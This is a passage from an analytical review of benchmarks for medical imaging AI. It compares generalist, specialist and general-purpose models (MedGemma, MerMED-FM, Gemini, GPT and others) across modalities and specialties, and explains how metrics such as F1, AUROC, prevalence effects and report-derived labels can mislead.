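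The number of modalities in a benchmark depends heavily on how they are counted. The survey lists 38 for GMAI-MMBench, while two papers introducing other benchmarks list 32 and four for the same benchmark. The count of four is from *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which groups all radiology images into one category. A claim of 40 modalities may therefore count several kinds of MRI or microscopy separately.

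MedXpertQA takes its questions from exams and textbooks rather than from labelled image collections. It has 4,460 questions, about 2,000 of them with images. Zuo and colleagues drew on licensing exams, radiology exams, a medical journal's picture quiz, and the board exams of 17 of the 25 American specialties that have their own board. The count of 17 includes questions without images, so some specialties may have few image questions. The ten image categories include diagrams, charts, tables and documents as well as radiology, pathology and photographs.

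The selection process also shaped the mix of specialties. Zuo and colleagues started with 10,868 image questions and kept mainly those that were hard for both people and AI. For example, they dropped a question if any one of a group of weaker models answered it correctly four times in a row. The best-represented specialties are therefore those with many hard questions, which are not necessarily those with the most patients.

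MedXpertQA is the only out-of-distribution test of MedGemma's image reading beyond the chest, and the results are weak. The 4-billion-weight version answered 24.4% of the image questions correctly, and the 27-billion-weight version answered 33.0%. Each question has five options, so guessing would give 20%.

### Newer benchmarks with results by specialty

The largest successor is *MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a team led by Stanford researchers. It contains 78,000 questions from 410 datasets in 27 medical and scientific domains. The team left out datasets that developers often use to train medical models, so a model is less likely to score well because it has already seen the data. Each image has up to 13 labels, including modality, body part, stain and institution, so users can break results down much more finely than by specialty.

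Scores varied widely across the breakdowns. Models generally scored lower on electron microscopy than on MRI or ordinary light microscopy. Within eye imaging and related techniques, they did better on near-infrared pictures than on OCT angiography, which maps the small blood vessels of the retina. D'Cunha and colleagues warn against attributing such gaps to rarity without checking how many images each category has. The best average over all eight versions of the tasks was only 0.453 out of 1, so the breakdowns mostly show which categories are harder for the models rather than where the models are safe to use.

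MMBU extends well beyond hospital medicine to include laboratory images and non-human specimens. This makes it useful to biologists, but it also means that not all of its 27 domains are clinical specialties. The eight people who checked the data and wrote the questions included a pathologist and a surgeon, and the others had backgrounds in biomedical engineering or informatics. Specialists in most of the fields did not review the questions, though this may not have introduced errors because the eight mostly worked with existing labels.

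Smaller benchmarks cover one field in more detail or add a missing modality. *EyeVQA* (2026) reports results by disease category within ophthalmology, and the best-performing model varies by category. A model's rank at recognising disease is also a poor predictor of its rank at pointing to the right place in the image. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) adds pathology images and ECGs (traces of the heart's electrical activity) to the X-rays, CT and MRI used in earlier tests for invented findings. It has 1,000 questions across five modalities and four question types, which would be about 50 per combination if they were evenly spread.

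Exam-based benchmarks in other languages face the same difficulty. *KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 50 models on Korean licensing questions with X-rays, CT, ECGs, ultrasound and endoscopy, and found that scores varied notably between modalities. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) has only 286 questions with images, spread unevenly across specialties. In a specialty with ten questions, one extra correct answer would raise the score by ten percentage points.

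### Radiology research concentrates on the chest

Studies of language models in radiology show a similar imbalance. *Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology* (Al Zaabi, Alshibli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 67 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and December 2024. Thoracic imaging was the largest field, with 16 studies (24%), followed by general radiology with 13 and cancer imaging with 11. PET and ultrasound were the least represented imaging methods.

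Even the chest studies provide less evidence about reading images than one might infer from these numbers. In 43 of the 67 studies (64%), the researchers gave the model only text, such as reports or request forms. Ten used images alone, and 12 combined images with text. Fifty-three studies (79%) took place at a single centre, and very few came from low- and middle-income countries. The review covers general language models as well as medical ones, and its search ended before most current generalist models appeared. It is best read as a summary of the areas radiology researchers had studied by the end of 2024.

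### The same organs on CT, MRI and PET

Comparing a model's scores across modalities is difficult because the datasets usually differ in patients and organs as well. A low score on PET might mean that PET is hard for the model or that the PET dataset contains harder organs. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) removed much of this problem in *How Well Do Segmentation Foundation Models Generalize Across Structural and Functional Medical Imaging?* by using data from patients who had two kinds of scan in one session.

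One test used 490 examinations that combined PET with CT and 464 that combined PET with MRI, with one patient per examination. CT and MRI show anatomy, while PET shows function, in this case using a sugar-like tracer. Radiologists checked and corrected outlines of 13 organs, from the brain to the bladder. The researchers then ran five foundation models that outline organs in 3D, without fine-tuning and on one scan at a time. They specified the organ to VISTA3D by number, to SAT by name and to the other three models by a single point inside it. These models only draw outlines, so they are not generalist in the sense used for MedGemma, but several of their developers claim that they cover a broad range of modalities.

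The table gives average Dice scores, where 1 is a perfect outline. The last row gives the scores for nnU-Net, a specialist model that the team trained on ten labelled cases from outside the collection.

| Model | CT | PET of the same patients | MRI | PET of the same patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA3D | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| nnInteractive | 0.481 | 0.342 | 0.511 | 0.217 |
| SAM-Med3D-turbo | 0.404 | 0.410 | 0.433 | 0.397 |
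| SegVol | 0.107 | 0.075 | 0.134 | 0.148 |
| SAT | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| nnU-Net, ten training cases | 0.686 | 0.605 | 0.652 | 0.560 |

VISTA3D was excellent on CT but almost useless on PET, where it scored lower in every patient. Its lung score fell from 0.920 on CT to 0.0002 on PET. The organs are visible on PET, since nnU-Net reached about 0.6 after training on only ten cases. A likely cause of VISTA3D's failure is that its software rescales every scan with fixed limits, from about −964 to 1,054, which suit CT but compress or cut off the very different values in a PET scan. The failure does not contradict the developers' results, which covered only CT, but a hospital that assumed a "foundation" model works on any scan would get nearly empty outlines on PET.

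PET was not always harder than CT. SAM-Med3D-turbo did slightly better on PET in 57% of patients. nnInteractive scored 0.880 on PET and 0.794 on CT for the brain, which absorbs a lot of sugar and so shows up brightly on PET. In the same PET/CT group, its score for the aorta fell from 0.236 on CT to 0.066 on PET. A score for one organ is therefore weak evidence about another, even in the same scan.

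SAT's near-zero scores should be interpreted with more caution. Its developers had reported 0.756 on CT and 0.634 on PET, so a score of 0.018 on ordinary CT scans suggests a technical mismatch. According to the implementation notes, the software for the other four models resized the outlines to match the original scan, but SAT's software saved them on a resized grid. If nobody realigned them before scoring, even a good outline would have missed the organ.

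The design has other limits. The team drew the PET outlines by copying them from the CT or MRI scan and correcting them, so some of the edges may be impossible to see on PET. The study covers only one tracer and no tumours, although finding tumours is a major reason for ordering a PET scan. nnInteractive also lets a user improve an outline with more clicks, but the study tested it with only one.

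### Fields with few tests or none

Nuclear medicine has a careful test of outlining organs but no comparable test of diagnosis. The named test sets of the four systems in the first table include no dental images, pregnancy scans or heart ultrasound. GMAI-MMBench and MMBU are large enough that they may include some, but a few questions averaged with many others would not amount to a test of the specialty. The two ECG benchmarks are no substitute for a test on heart ultrasound, because an ECG trace does not show how the heart's valves and walls move.

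Two of XMedGPT's test sets, PneumoniaMNIST and VinDr-PCXR, consist of children's chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues combine each with other sets in their headline scores. XMedGPT scores 0.821 out of 1 on the group with PneumoniaMNIST, which also includes organ scans and skin photographs, and 0.262 on the group with VinDr-PCXR, which also includes spine X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. The PRIMED experiments included an eye disease of premature babies, but the team had fine-tuned the model on those images. Alfattni also mentions work on children's brain tumours, but with neurology models rather than generalist ones. A children's hospital could not learn from any of this how a generalist model handles, for example, the growing skeleton, where a normal growth plate can look like a fracture to an untrained eye.

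Endoscopy has somewhat more evidence. XMedGPT's tests include questions about marked regions in endoscopy images, and He and colleagues included gastroenterology in their 28-dataset benchmark for MedDr. Sellergren and colleagues cite an outside project that used MedGemma to answer questions about images of the digestive tract, and another on mammogram reports. All of these involve still images or text, whereas endoscopists work with a moving camera, and XMedGPT cannot process video.

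### Beyond naming and describing

The tests also cover some tasks more than others. Zhou and colleagues tested MerMED-FM only on classifying images and list prognosis, outlining and report writing as future work. In MMBU, 250 of the 410 datasets are for classification, 84 contain outlines and 76 contain boxes. Most of the outlines mark a region for the model to name, so they do not test whether it can draw an outline itself. The benchmark has no questions about how a disease will develop.

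Locating a finding gets less attention than naming it, and models do it less well. In D'Cunha and colleagues' fullest test, the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, chose the right label in 58.0% of multiple-choice classification questions. When it had to draw a box, the box overlapped well enough with the correct one in only 24.3% of cases. MedGemma's 27-billion-weight version scored 0.16 out of 1 for the overlap of its boxes around chest anatomy, even though its training data included such boxes. At the Guangzhou hospital, XMedGPT answered 94.0% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but its boxes around lesions scored 0.431. These measures are on different scales, but a hospital that saw only the multiple-choice score would get a misleading impression of how well the model can locate a tumour.

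Few tests include requests that a model should refuse. Yang and colleagues tested this by asking for organs that were not in the image, such as the right kidney. XMedGPT recognised 83% of these requests, and the earlier models in the comparison recognised none.

Prognosis has the least evidence relative to its importance. Yang and colleagues trained XMedGPT to make three forecasts and tested each on patients from other centres.

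| Forecast | Patients for training | Patients for testing | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer under control for more than 14 months on targeted drugs | 323 | 107 | 0.725 (0.636–0.812) |
| Alive two years after a lung cancer diagnosis | 420 | 133 | 0.706 (0.604–0.803) |
| Alive after one year with glioblastoma, a brain tumour | 585 | 163 | 0.720 (0.634–0.800) |

The model ranked a random pair of patients correctly about seven times in ten, which is better than guessing but leaves a lot of room for error in treatment decisions. The intervals are wide because the groups are small, and Yang and colleagues say larger studies at several centres are needed before clinical use. All three forecasts concern cancer, and there are no similar results here for the progress of other diseases, such as kidney disease or glaucoma.

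The first of these forecasts also draws on several visits and combines CT with the patient's history, gene mutations and treatment, whereas most tests present a single image from a single day. *MedMASLab* (2026) uses the Med-CMR benchmark, which has separate categories for predicting change over time, combining several sources and recognising rare conditions. A separate score for each category would be more informative than another average, although exam-style questions cannot show whether a model would notice a slowly growing nodule in a real series of scans.

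Almost no tests check whether models can combine different images of one patient. The closest evidence is from Choi and colleagues, who found that every model did worse on exam questions with several images than on questions with one. The best model still scored 96.9% over the whole exam, so the weakness may be small for the strongest models, at least when someone has already selected the relevant images. Zhang and colleagues' paired PET and CT scans would suit a harder test. Their study gave the models each scan separately, but a radiologist reads the two together, using the CT to work out which organ a bright spot on the PET belongs to.

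## How generalists compare with specialist and general-purpose models

A hospital considering a generalist model could instead buy or train a specialist model for each task, or use a general-purpose model such as Gemini or GPT. In published tests, generalist and specialist models often score about the same. General-purpose models have improved quickly since 2025 and now lead on some tests, but they still do badly on some kinds of image.

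### MerMED-FM against eight other encoders

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned MerMED-FM and eight other encoders on the same tasks. Six were specialists: RadDINO for chest X-rays, Merlin for CT, USFM for ultrasound, UNI for tissue, RETFound for the eye and PanDerm for skin. The other two were BiomedCLIP, which has broad medical training like MerMED-FM, and DINO, which was trained only on everyday photographs.

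The main reported result is a mean AUROC of 0.935 for MerMED-FM, 0.933 for DINO and 0.919 for BiomedCLIP. These means appear to mix public datasets with hospital data, and the paper gives different averages in different places. For CT, the average is 0.943 in the abstract, 0.975 in the main text and 0.990 in a table. The scores for individual datasets are a better guide, so the results below average those for the 25 public datasets.

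| Images (number of datasets) | MerMED-FM | Specialist model | DINO | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (3) | 0.941 | 0.898 (RadDINO) | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| CT slices (4) | 0.990 | 0.977 (Merlin) | 0.987 | 0.974 |
| Breast ultrasound (3) | 0.950 | 0.939 (USFM) | 0.956 | 0.909 |
| Tissue patches (2) | 0.999 | 0.999 (UNI) | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Retinal photographs (7) | 0.899 | 0.910 (RETFound) | 0.905 | 0.885 |
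| Retinal OCT (2) | 0.994 | 0.973 (RETFound) | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Skin (4) | 0.931 | 0.938 (PanDerm) | 0.924 | 0.921 |
| All 25 | 0.946 | 0.939 | 0.946 | 0.932 |

MerMED-FM's lead over DINO disappears on the public datasets. MerMED-FM still beats the specialist models by about 0.006 on average before rounding, but nearly two-thirds of that margin comes from one pneumonia dataset, where it scored 0.890 and RadDINO scored 0.793. DINO scored 0.888 there and BiomedCLIP 0.891. RadDINO is a chest X-ray model and DINO was trained on everyday photographs, so the most likely explanation for RadDINO losing by that much is that something went wrong in fine-tuning it.

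MerMED-FM beats Merlin more consistently. It scored 0.974 against Merlin's 0.940 on one set of lung cancer images, and it was also ahead on the other three CT datasets. However, Merlin is designed for whole 3D scans and these tests use single slices, so the format probably favoured MerMED-FM.

How MerMED-FM compares with RETFound depends on the type of eye image. MerMED-FM scored higher on both OCT datasets, with 0.998 against 0.960 on one of them. On retinal photographs, RETFound scored higher on five of the seven datasets, including all three for diabetic retinopathy. MerMED-FM scored higher on one glaucoma dataset (0.957 against 0.937) and lower on the other (0.836 against 0.847).

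PanDerm beat MerMED-FM on three of the four skin datasets, although one of those differences was small enough to be due to chance. PanDerm was trained on millions of skin images, and MerMED-FM on about 400,000. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that MerMED-FM did not outperform specialist models in dermatology or pathology.

Both tissue datasets are too easy to separate the models, since even DINO, which had no medical pretraining, scored 0.999 on each. MerMED-FM's tie with UNI is therefore weak evidence that it learns more efficiently, even though UNI trained on more than 100 million tissue patches and MerMED-FM on about one million. The tuberculosis X-rays and one of the COVID-19 CT datasets are also too easy, with all four models scoring at least 0.999.

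Fine-tuning may also reduce the differences. Every encoder went through 50 rounds of training on labelled images of the task, which could offset much of the disadvantage of pretraining on everyday photographs. Medical pretraining should matter more when labels are scarce, and some evidence supports this. With a tenth of the ultrasound training data, MerMED-FM had an F1 score of 0.708, compared with 0.662 for USFM and 0.656 for DINO. On tissue and skin, however, it still trailed UNI and PanDerm when trained on small amounts of data.

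### The Singapore hospital results

Zhou and colleagues also used nine datasets from a group of Singapore hospitals, which are less curated than the public ones.

| Task | MerMED-FM | Specialist model | DINO | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five chest X-ray findings | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.760 |
| Liver lesions on CT | 0.916 | 0.939 | 0.937 | 0.953 |
| Stomach tissue | 0.970 | 0.961 | 0.965 | 0.966 |
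| Diabetic macular oedema, photographs | 0.820 | 0.777 | 0.794 | 0.772 |
| Diabetic macular oedema, OCT | 0.975 | about 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.917 | 0.936 | 0.928 | 0.907 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.937 | 0.849 | 0.935 | 0.877 |
| Glaucoma | 0.816 | 0.837 | 0.814 | 0.810 |
| Myopic macular degeneration | 0.939 | 0.951 | 0.917 | 0.947 |

MerMED-FM does slightly better against DINO here, leading on seven of the nine tasks and averaging 0.900 to DINO's 0.894. It beats the specialist model on four tasks and trails on five, though one of the four, the chest X-ray task, is effectively a tie. On that task, MerMED-FM is better at detecting a collapsed lung or a rib fracture, while the specialist, RadDINO, is better at detecting pneumonia, fluid in the lungs or a lung mass.

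The liver result is due to MerMED-FM's low score of 0.644 for focal nodular hyperplasia, where BiomedCLIP scored 0.974 and Merlin 0.937. MerMED-FM had the best average of the four models on the other six lesion types.

The software also missed more than half of the cases of age-related macular degeneration (sensitivity 46.5%), despite a high AUROC of 0.937. It picks the category with the highest probability, which can favour common categories over rare ones. A different cut-off might catch many more cases.

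### What the significance tests measured

Zhou and colleagues trained each model five times on each dataset, with different random choices each time, and tested whether the average scores differed. They also reported Cohen's d, a measure of how large a difference is relative to the spread of the results:

d = (average AUROC of one model − average AUROC of the other) / spread between runs

On the pneumonia dataset, the difference between MerMED-FM and RadDINO was 0.097. The published intervals imply a spread of about 0.005, so Cohen's d, the difference divided by the spread, is about 20. This spread is between repeated runs of the same software on the same test images, so the high d shows that the training is very stable but gives little information about how much the result would change with other patients. Researchers often call a d of 0.8 large, but they usually apply that rule to differences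 between people.

Stable training can make a trivial difference look important. On one COVID-19 dataset, MerMED-FM's AUROC was 0.00078 higher than Merlin's, a statistically significant difference with a d of 6.37. For every 10,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, MerMED-FM ranked about eight more correctly. Zhou and colleagues call a difference on a lung cancer dataset "clinically relevant" because d was 3.51, but d alone can't support that conclusion.

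Variation between patients is usually much larger. For a hypothetical test with 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients and an AUROC of 0.90, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.84 to 0.96. Many of MerMED-FM's published intervals extend less than 0.01 either side of the estimate. The team could measure this variation by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test set, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all. If MerMED-FM lost its lead in many of those samples, the lead would be weak evidence that it performs better.

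The statistics also contain errors. For several comparisons with BiomedCLIP, the columns for the difference and the test statistic contain AUROC scores and their intervals instead. This happens for the liver scans, where Zhou and colleagues say the models did not differ significantly. MerMED-FM's interval was 0.901 to 0.931 and BiomedCLIP's was 0.948 to 0.958, so by the team's own method BiomedCLIP was probably better. The table also gives RETFound's lead on a retinopathy dataset as 0.006, although the two scores differ by 0.050. The *MerMED-FM Model Card* still cites the 2025 preprint rather than a journal version, so a corrected table may yet appear.

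### MedGemma against Gemini

MerMED-FM needs fine-tuning for each task, but MedGemma can answer from a prompt, so MedGemma is most comparable to general-purpose models that do the same. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* compares MedGemma with Gemini 3 Pro, and Sellergren and colleagues provide earlier scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chest X-ray scores below are F1, and the others are accuracy, all out of 100.

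| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | MedGemma 1.5 | Same source in MedGemma's training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue patches | 42.7 | 59.1 | 70.0 | Yes |
| Diabetic retinopathy grades | 27.7 | 63.4 | 76.8 | Yes |
| Skin conditions | 81.0 | 84.0 | 73.5 | Yes |
| Chest X-rays, five findings (MIMIC-CXR) | 85.8 | 85.0 | 89.5 | Yes |
| Chest X-rays, five findings (CheXpert) | 37.0 | 51.2 | 48.2 | No |
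| Chest X-rays, three findings (ChestX-ray14) | 39.2 | 46.9 | 48.4 | No |
| MedXpertQA exam questions | – | 74.4 | 26.4 | No |

MedGemma 1.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro on tissue and eye images, which is impressive for a model with only 4 billion weights. But all of its clear wins in this table are on data similar to its training data. Retinopathy grades, for example, depend partly on where graders draw the line between neighbouring levels. A model trained on photographs from the same screening programme can learn to match those graders, and that part of its lead may not carry over to another clinic. On the two out-of-distribution chest X-ray tests, each model won once, by three points or less.

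MedGemma trailed by 10.5 points on skin conditions and by 12.8 on VQA-RAD's questions about radiology images, even though it had trained on data from both sources. The largest gap was on MedXpertQA, where the score covers questions with and without images. On the text questions alone, MedGemma scored 16.4 against 78.2, so much of the gap comes from medical knowledge and reasoning rather than reading images.

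A comparison with Gemma 3, the model that Google adapted, better isolates the effect of medical training. Sellergren and colleagues report that, on images from new sources, this training raised the 4-billion-weight model's score from 32.6 to 48.1 on CheXpert and from 32.0 to 50.1 on ChestX-ray14. On MedXpertQA's image questions, the score rose only from 22.3 to 24.4. Medical training improved the model's recognition of common chest findings but did little to help it work through hard cases.

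MedGemma's lead over Gemini has also shrunk. The first 4-billion-parameter MedGemma beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 37 points on retinopathy and 27 on tissue, while MedGemma 1.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 13 on retinopathy and 11 on tissue. Google changed some prompts between the two comparisons, which may explain part of the drop, but much of it comes from Gemini's higher scores.

MedGemma 1.5 had mixed results against specialist models on three tasks. When drawing boxes around chest anatomy, it scored 38.0 out of 100 for overlap with the reference boxes, compared with 30.7 to 34.4 for CoCa-CXR, a model made for chest X-rays. It scored slightly lower than BioViL-T at judging whether a chest condition had improved or worsened (65.7 versus 68.5), and almost matched PolyPath at writing diagnoses from tissue slides (49.4 versus 49.8). MedGemma's training included data from the same source as each test.

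ReXrank is an independent leaderboard for chest X-ray reports. Sellergren and colleagues note that in February 2026 the first MedGemma ranked first on one measure of report errors for two collections, but only in the middle for two others. They also acknowledge that the best pathology encoders beat MedGemma's encoder on several tasks, and recommend that developers compare it with alternatives on their own task.

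### Newer general-purpose models on hard radiology cases

General-purpose models have recently improved the fastest. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5 scored roughly 10 to 40 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on MedXpertQA's image questions and two mammogram datasets.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) is a benchmark of 50 difficult CT, MRI and X-ray cases from a team at Ashoka University in India, who keep the cases private. Board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly in September 2025, and the best model, GPT-5, diagnosed 30%. On the 13 MRI cases, radiologists scored 98%, GPT-5 scored 45% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored zero.

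Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% when used through its website, while trainee radiologists had scored 45%. The model averaged 57% over three runs when developers accessed it directly and let it reason for longer. In one case, GPT-5 had mistaken an inflamed appendix for a folded bowel. Gemini 3 Pro found the appendix, described the swelling around it and ruled out similar conditions.

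RadLE 2.0, released in 2026, has 200 cases and also tests whether a model can recognise when to leave a diagnosis to a doctor. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains the scoring. Models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and can answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A confident answer earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong.

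Each of the 200 cases is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum of 2,000. Suppose one model answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right. It gains 1,200 points and loses 800, for a total of 400. Another answers only 120 cases, gets 108 right and responds "I don't know" to the rest. It gains 1,080 points and loses 120, for a total of 960, even though it made fewer correct diagnoses.

Radiologists scored 988.7 on this measure, and the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The gap in accuracy alone was much smaller, and Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine did worse. As groups, they tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, with medium or high confidence. Medical training evidently doesn't teach a model when to decline to answer, perhaps because most medical benchmarks give no credit for declining.

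Models seem to have more trouble recognizing what an image shows than working out the diagnosis from it. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 study of chest imaging in the journal *Radiology*, in which model accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when experts described the images in words. A good medical encoder could help, if a larger model can use its output.

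High scores on public exams can hide this weakness. The data company Mercor wrote 200 new image questions in the style of MedXpertQA. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the public questions and 64.7% on the new ones, Opus 5 fell from 79.8% to 64.1%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 83.5% to 62.7%. The new questions may be harder, or the models may have seen some of the public ones during training. Even the lower scores are far above MedGemma 1.5's 26.4% on the public benchmark, although that figure also includes text questions.

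### A ten-year-old design on skin cancer

General-purpose models can still perform much worse than a small specialist model. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 200 skin lesions with biopsy results. Lynch, a dermatologist, gave the models an ordinary close-up and a magnified photograph of each lesion and asked them to choose among six diagnoses. The specialist model was Inception v3, a 2015 network design that Lynch fine-tuned for about 20 minutes on 68,011 skin images.

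The specialist model correctly diagnosed 125 lesions (62%), compared with 84 for GPT-6 Astra and 85 for Claude Fable 5.1 (42% each). Counting second choices raised the totals to 173, 134 and 138, respectively. The general-purpose models overused certain diagnoses. GPT-6 Astra identified all 25 basal cell carcinomas, but it gave that diagnosis to 75 lesions in total, including 14 of the 30 melanomas. Claude Fable 5.1 diagnosed actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, in 53 lesions when only 20 had it.

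Lynch's questions are very different from those in Google's skin test, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Gemini 3 Pro's 84.0% on that test. Google's test covers 136 skin conditions and gives each question three randomly chosen wrong answers, many of which should be easy to rule out. Lynch used six diagnoses that can look alike, and every harmless lesion in the set had worried a clinician enough to take a biopsy.

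The specialist model had a clear advantage because its training images came from the archive of the same international collaboration that released the test images. Lynch removed all photographs of the test patients from the training set, but the model could still learn how the archive's photographs tend to look. A fairer test would use lesions from a clinic that contributed to neither set. Even with this advantage, the specialist model recognised only 13 of the 30 melanomas, compared with 8 for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Fable 5.1, so none of the three could safely be used to decide which patients to send home.

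### Accuracy, flexibility and control

Specialist models are easiest to justify when a hospital has one well-defined task and enough labelled images. They can be accurate, cheap and private. Lynch's network, for example, runs in a phone's web browser without uploading the photograph, but it can choose among only six skin diagnoses.

Sellergren and colleagues base their case for MedGemma largely on flexibility. Developers can adapt one model to X-rays, tissue and skin images with the same software, and it can also write text. In their fine-tuning experiments, MedGemma's advantage over Gemma 3 was especially large with only 10% of the training data. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, Gemma 3 gave every image the more common answer, whereas MedGemma learned to tell the two groups apart.

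Sellergren and colleagues also argue that MedGemma gives a hospital more control than a general-purpose model that runs on a company's servers. The hospital can keep patients' images on its own computers, work offline and keep using exactly the version it tested. Computing costs are also lower, and the most expensive model in their comparison costs 500 times as much as the smaller MedGemma. They say the largest general-purpose models may still be the better choice for users who don't have these constraints and want the best performance across many tasks.

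A hospital might therefore choose MedGemma over Gemini or GPT for its lower cost and local control, or over specialist models for its flexibility. However, small specialist models are cheaper still, and Gemini and GPT are at least as flexible. MedGemma fits best where a hospital has several imaging tasks, few labelled images for each and a good reason to keep its data in-house. A hospital can also combine models, for example by letting a large general-purpose model call MedGemma as a tool.

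A buyer needs to see a model's score for each task. MerMED-FM, for example, had the best average of four models across six types of liver lesion but came last on the seventh. A buyer would need the same detail for the Chinese system published in *Science* that 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) calls the world's first expert-level general imaging AI.

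## What benchmark scores do and do not show

A score for a single task is easier to interpret than an average, but it still needs a baseline. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives the model's accuracy as 61.1% on questions about CT volumes and 64.7% on questions about MRI volumes. Every question had a yes or no answer, and Google balanced the cases so that half had the condition. Random guessing would score 50% on average, so the model beat chance by about 11 points on CT and 15 on MRI.

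The CT and MRI tests each covered seven conditions, including lung nodules, appendicitis and bleeding in the brain on CT, and torn knee cartilage and multiple sclerosis on MRI. Gemini 3 Pro did no better, with 61.0% on CT and 55.5% on MRI. The CT test has 1,229 examples, so its margin of error is nearly 3 points either way, about the size of MedGemma 1.5's gain over MedGemma 1.

The prompt also included the patient's history from the original report. A history of sudden, severe headache makes a brain bleed more likely even without the scan, so some of the correct answers may have come from the history. Google could measure this by running the test with the history but without the scan.

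The report's appendix adds a test on CT-RATE, the public chest CT collection, with 18 conditions and no history in the prompt. Most of these conditions are absent from most scans, so Google used F1 instead of accuracy:

F1 = 2 × correct positives / (2 × correct positives + false alarms + missed cases)

MedGemma 1.5 had an F1 score of 26.9 out of 100, compared with 23.5 for MedGemma 1 and 8.5 for Gemini 3 Flash. Google attributes the gap between MedGemma and Gemini to medical training. But F1 doesn't count correct negative answers, so it favours models that answer yes often. If 16% of scans show a condition, a program that always answers yes scores 27.6, and one that always answers no scores 0. Gemini 3 Flash may have scored low simply because it answered no too often. Sensitivity and specificity for each condition would show whether this explains the gap, but they are not in the appendix.

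### From a balanced test to a clinic

In a clinic, usually fewer than half of the patients have the condition being tested for. If MedGemma 1.5's sensitivity and specificity on CT were both 61%, and 50 of 1,000 patients had the condition, the model would flag about 30 of those 50 and about 370 of the 950 patients without it. Only about 8% of its positive results would be correct.

| Patients who have the condition | Positive results that are correct | Cleared patients who have the condition | Accuracy of always answering no |
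|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 39% | 50% |
| 20% | 28% | 14% | 80% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 3.3% | 95% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 99% |

The model's accuracy is 61% in every row. At a prevalence of 5%, a positive result raises the chance of disease from 5% to 7.6%, and a negative one lowers it to 3.3%. Neither change is large enough to affect most decisions.

Google reports only the combined accuracy, which many pairs of sensitivity and specificity could produce. If sensitivity were 90% and specificity 32%, then 6.5% of positive results would be correct at the same prevalence. If the two figures were reversed, 14% would be correct, but the model would miss about two-thirds of patients with the condition.

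### Labels taken from reports

The correct answers in these CT and MRI tests come from radiologists' reports. Google's software searched each report for mentions of a condition, Gemini extracted the label, and a radiologist checked a random sample. If the report didn't mention a condition, the label was "absent".

Radiologists don't list everything they see. Someone reading a scan for suspected appendicitis may leave out a small kidney stone that the patient has had for years. If a benchmark takes its labels from the radiologist's report, a model that finds the stone is marked wrong. On a test with equal numbers of "present" and "absent" cases, a perfect model would score 95% if one in ten "absent" cases really had the condition.

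How Google counted unmentioned conditions may also explain part of the gap between two chest X-ray scores. MedGemma 1.5 had an F1 of 89.5 on one test set from the MIMIC-CXR collection and 41.5 on another, for the same five conditions. Gemini 3 Pro had a similar gap, with scores of 85.0 and 39.4. For the first set, radiologists had reviewed the labels, and Google left out any condition that was uncertain or unmentioned. For the second, Google used the original labels and counted those conditions as absent.

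The two sets contain different cases, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. Leaving out unmentioned conditions removes many healthy cases, which makes a high F1 easier to get. If 80% of the remaining cases were positive, a model that always answered yes would have an F1 of 88.9.

### The wording of the question

Google's developers tuned MedGemma 1.5's prompts by hand on training and validation data. This is reasonable for a product, but it can bias a comparison in MedGemma's favor if the other models' prompts aren't tuned as carefully.

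Small changes to the prompt and the reply limit can greatly change a model's benchmark score. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked several models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. With the usual prompt, LLaVA-Med answered 447 of 452 questions (98.9%) about findings that radiologists had marked. When the researchers dropped the instruction to reply in one word and limited replies to 128 tokens, it answered only 1.5% of them. A test that counted missing answers as wrong would then have given it a score of at most 1.5%, even though the model and the images were the same.

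### Reports that match in the wrong places

Written reports are harder to score than yes-or-no answers, and a word-overlap measure such as ROUGE-L can favour the worse of two reports. Suppose a radiologist writes: "The heart size is normal. There is no pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. There is a 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe." Two models describe the same X-ray:

| Model's report | ROUGE-L |
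|---|---|
| The heart size is normal. There is no pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. The lungs are clear. | 0.67 |
| 9 mm nodule right upper lobe. Otherwise normal. | 0.39 |

The first report misses a possible cancer but scores much higher, because most of the radiologist's words describe normal anatomy.

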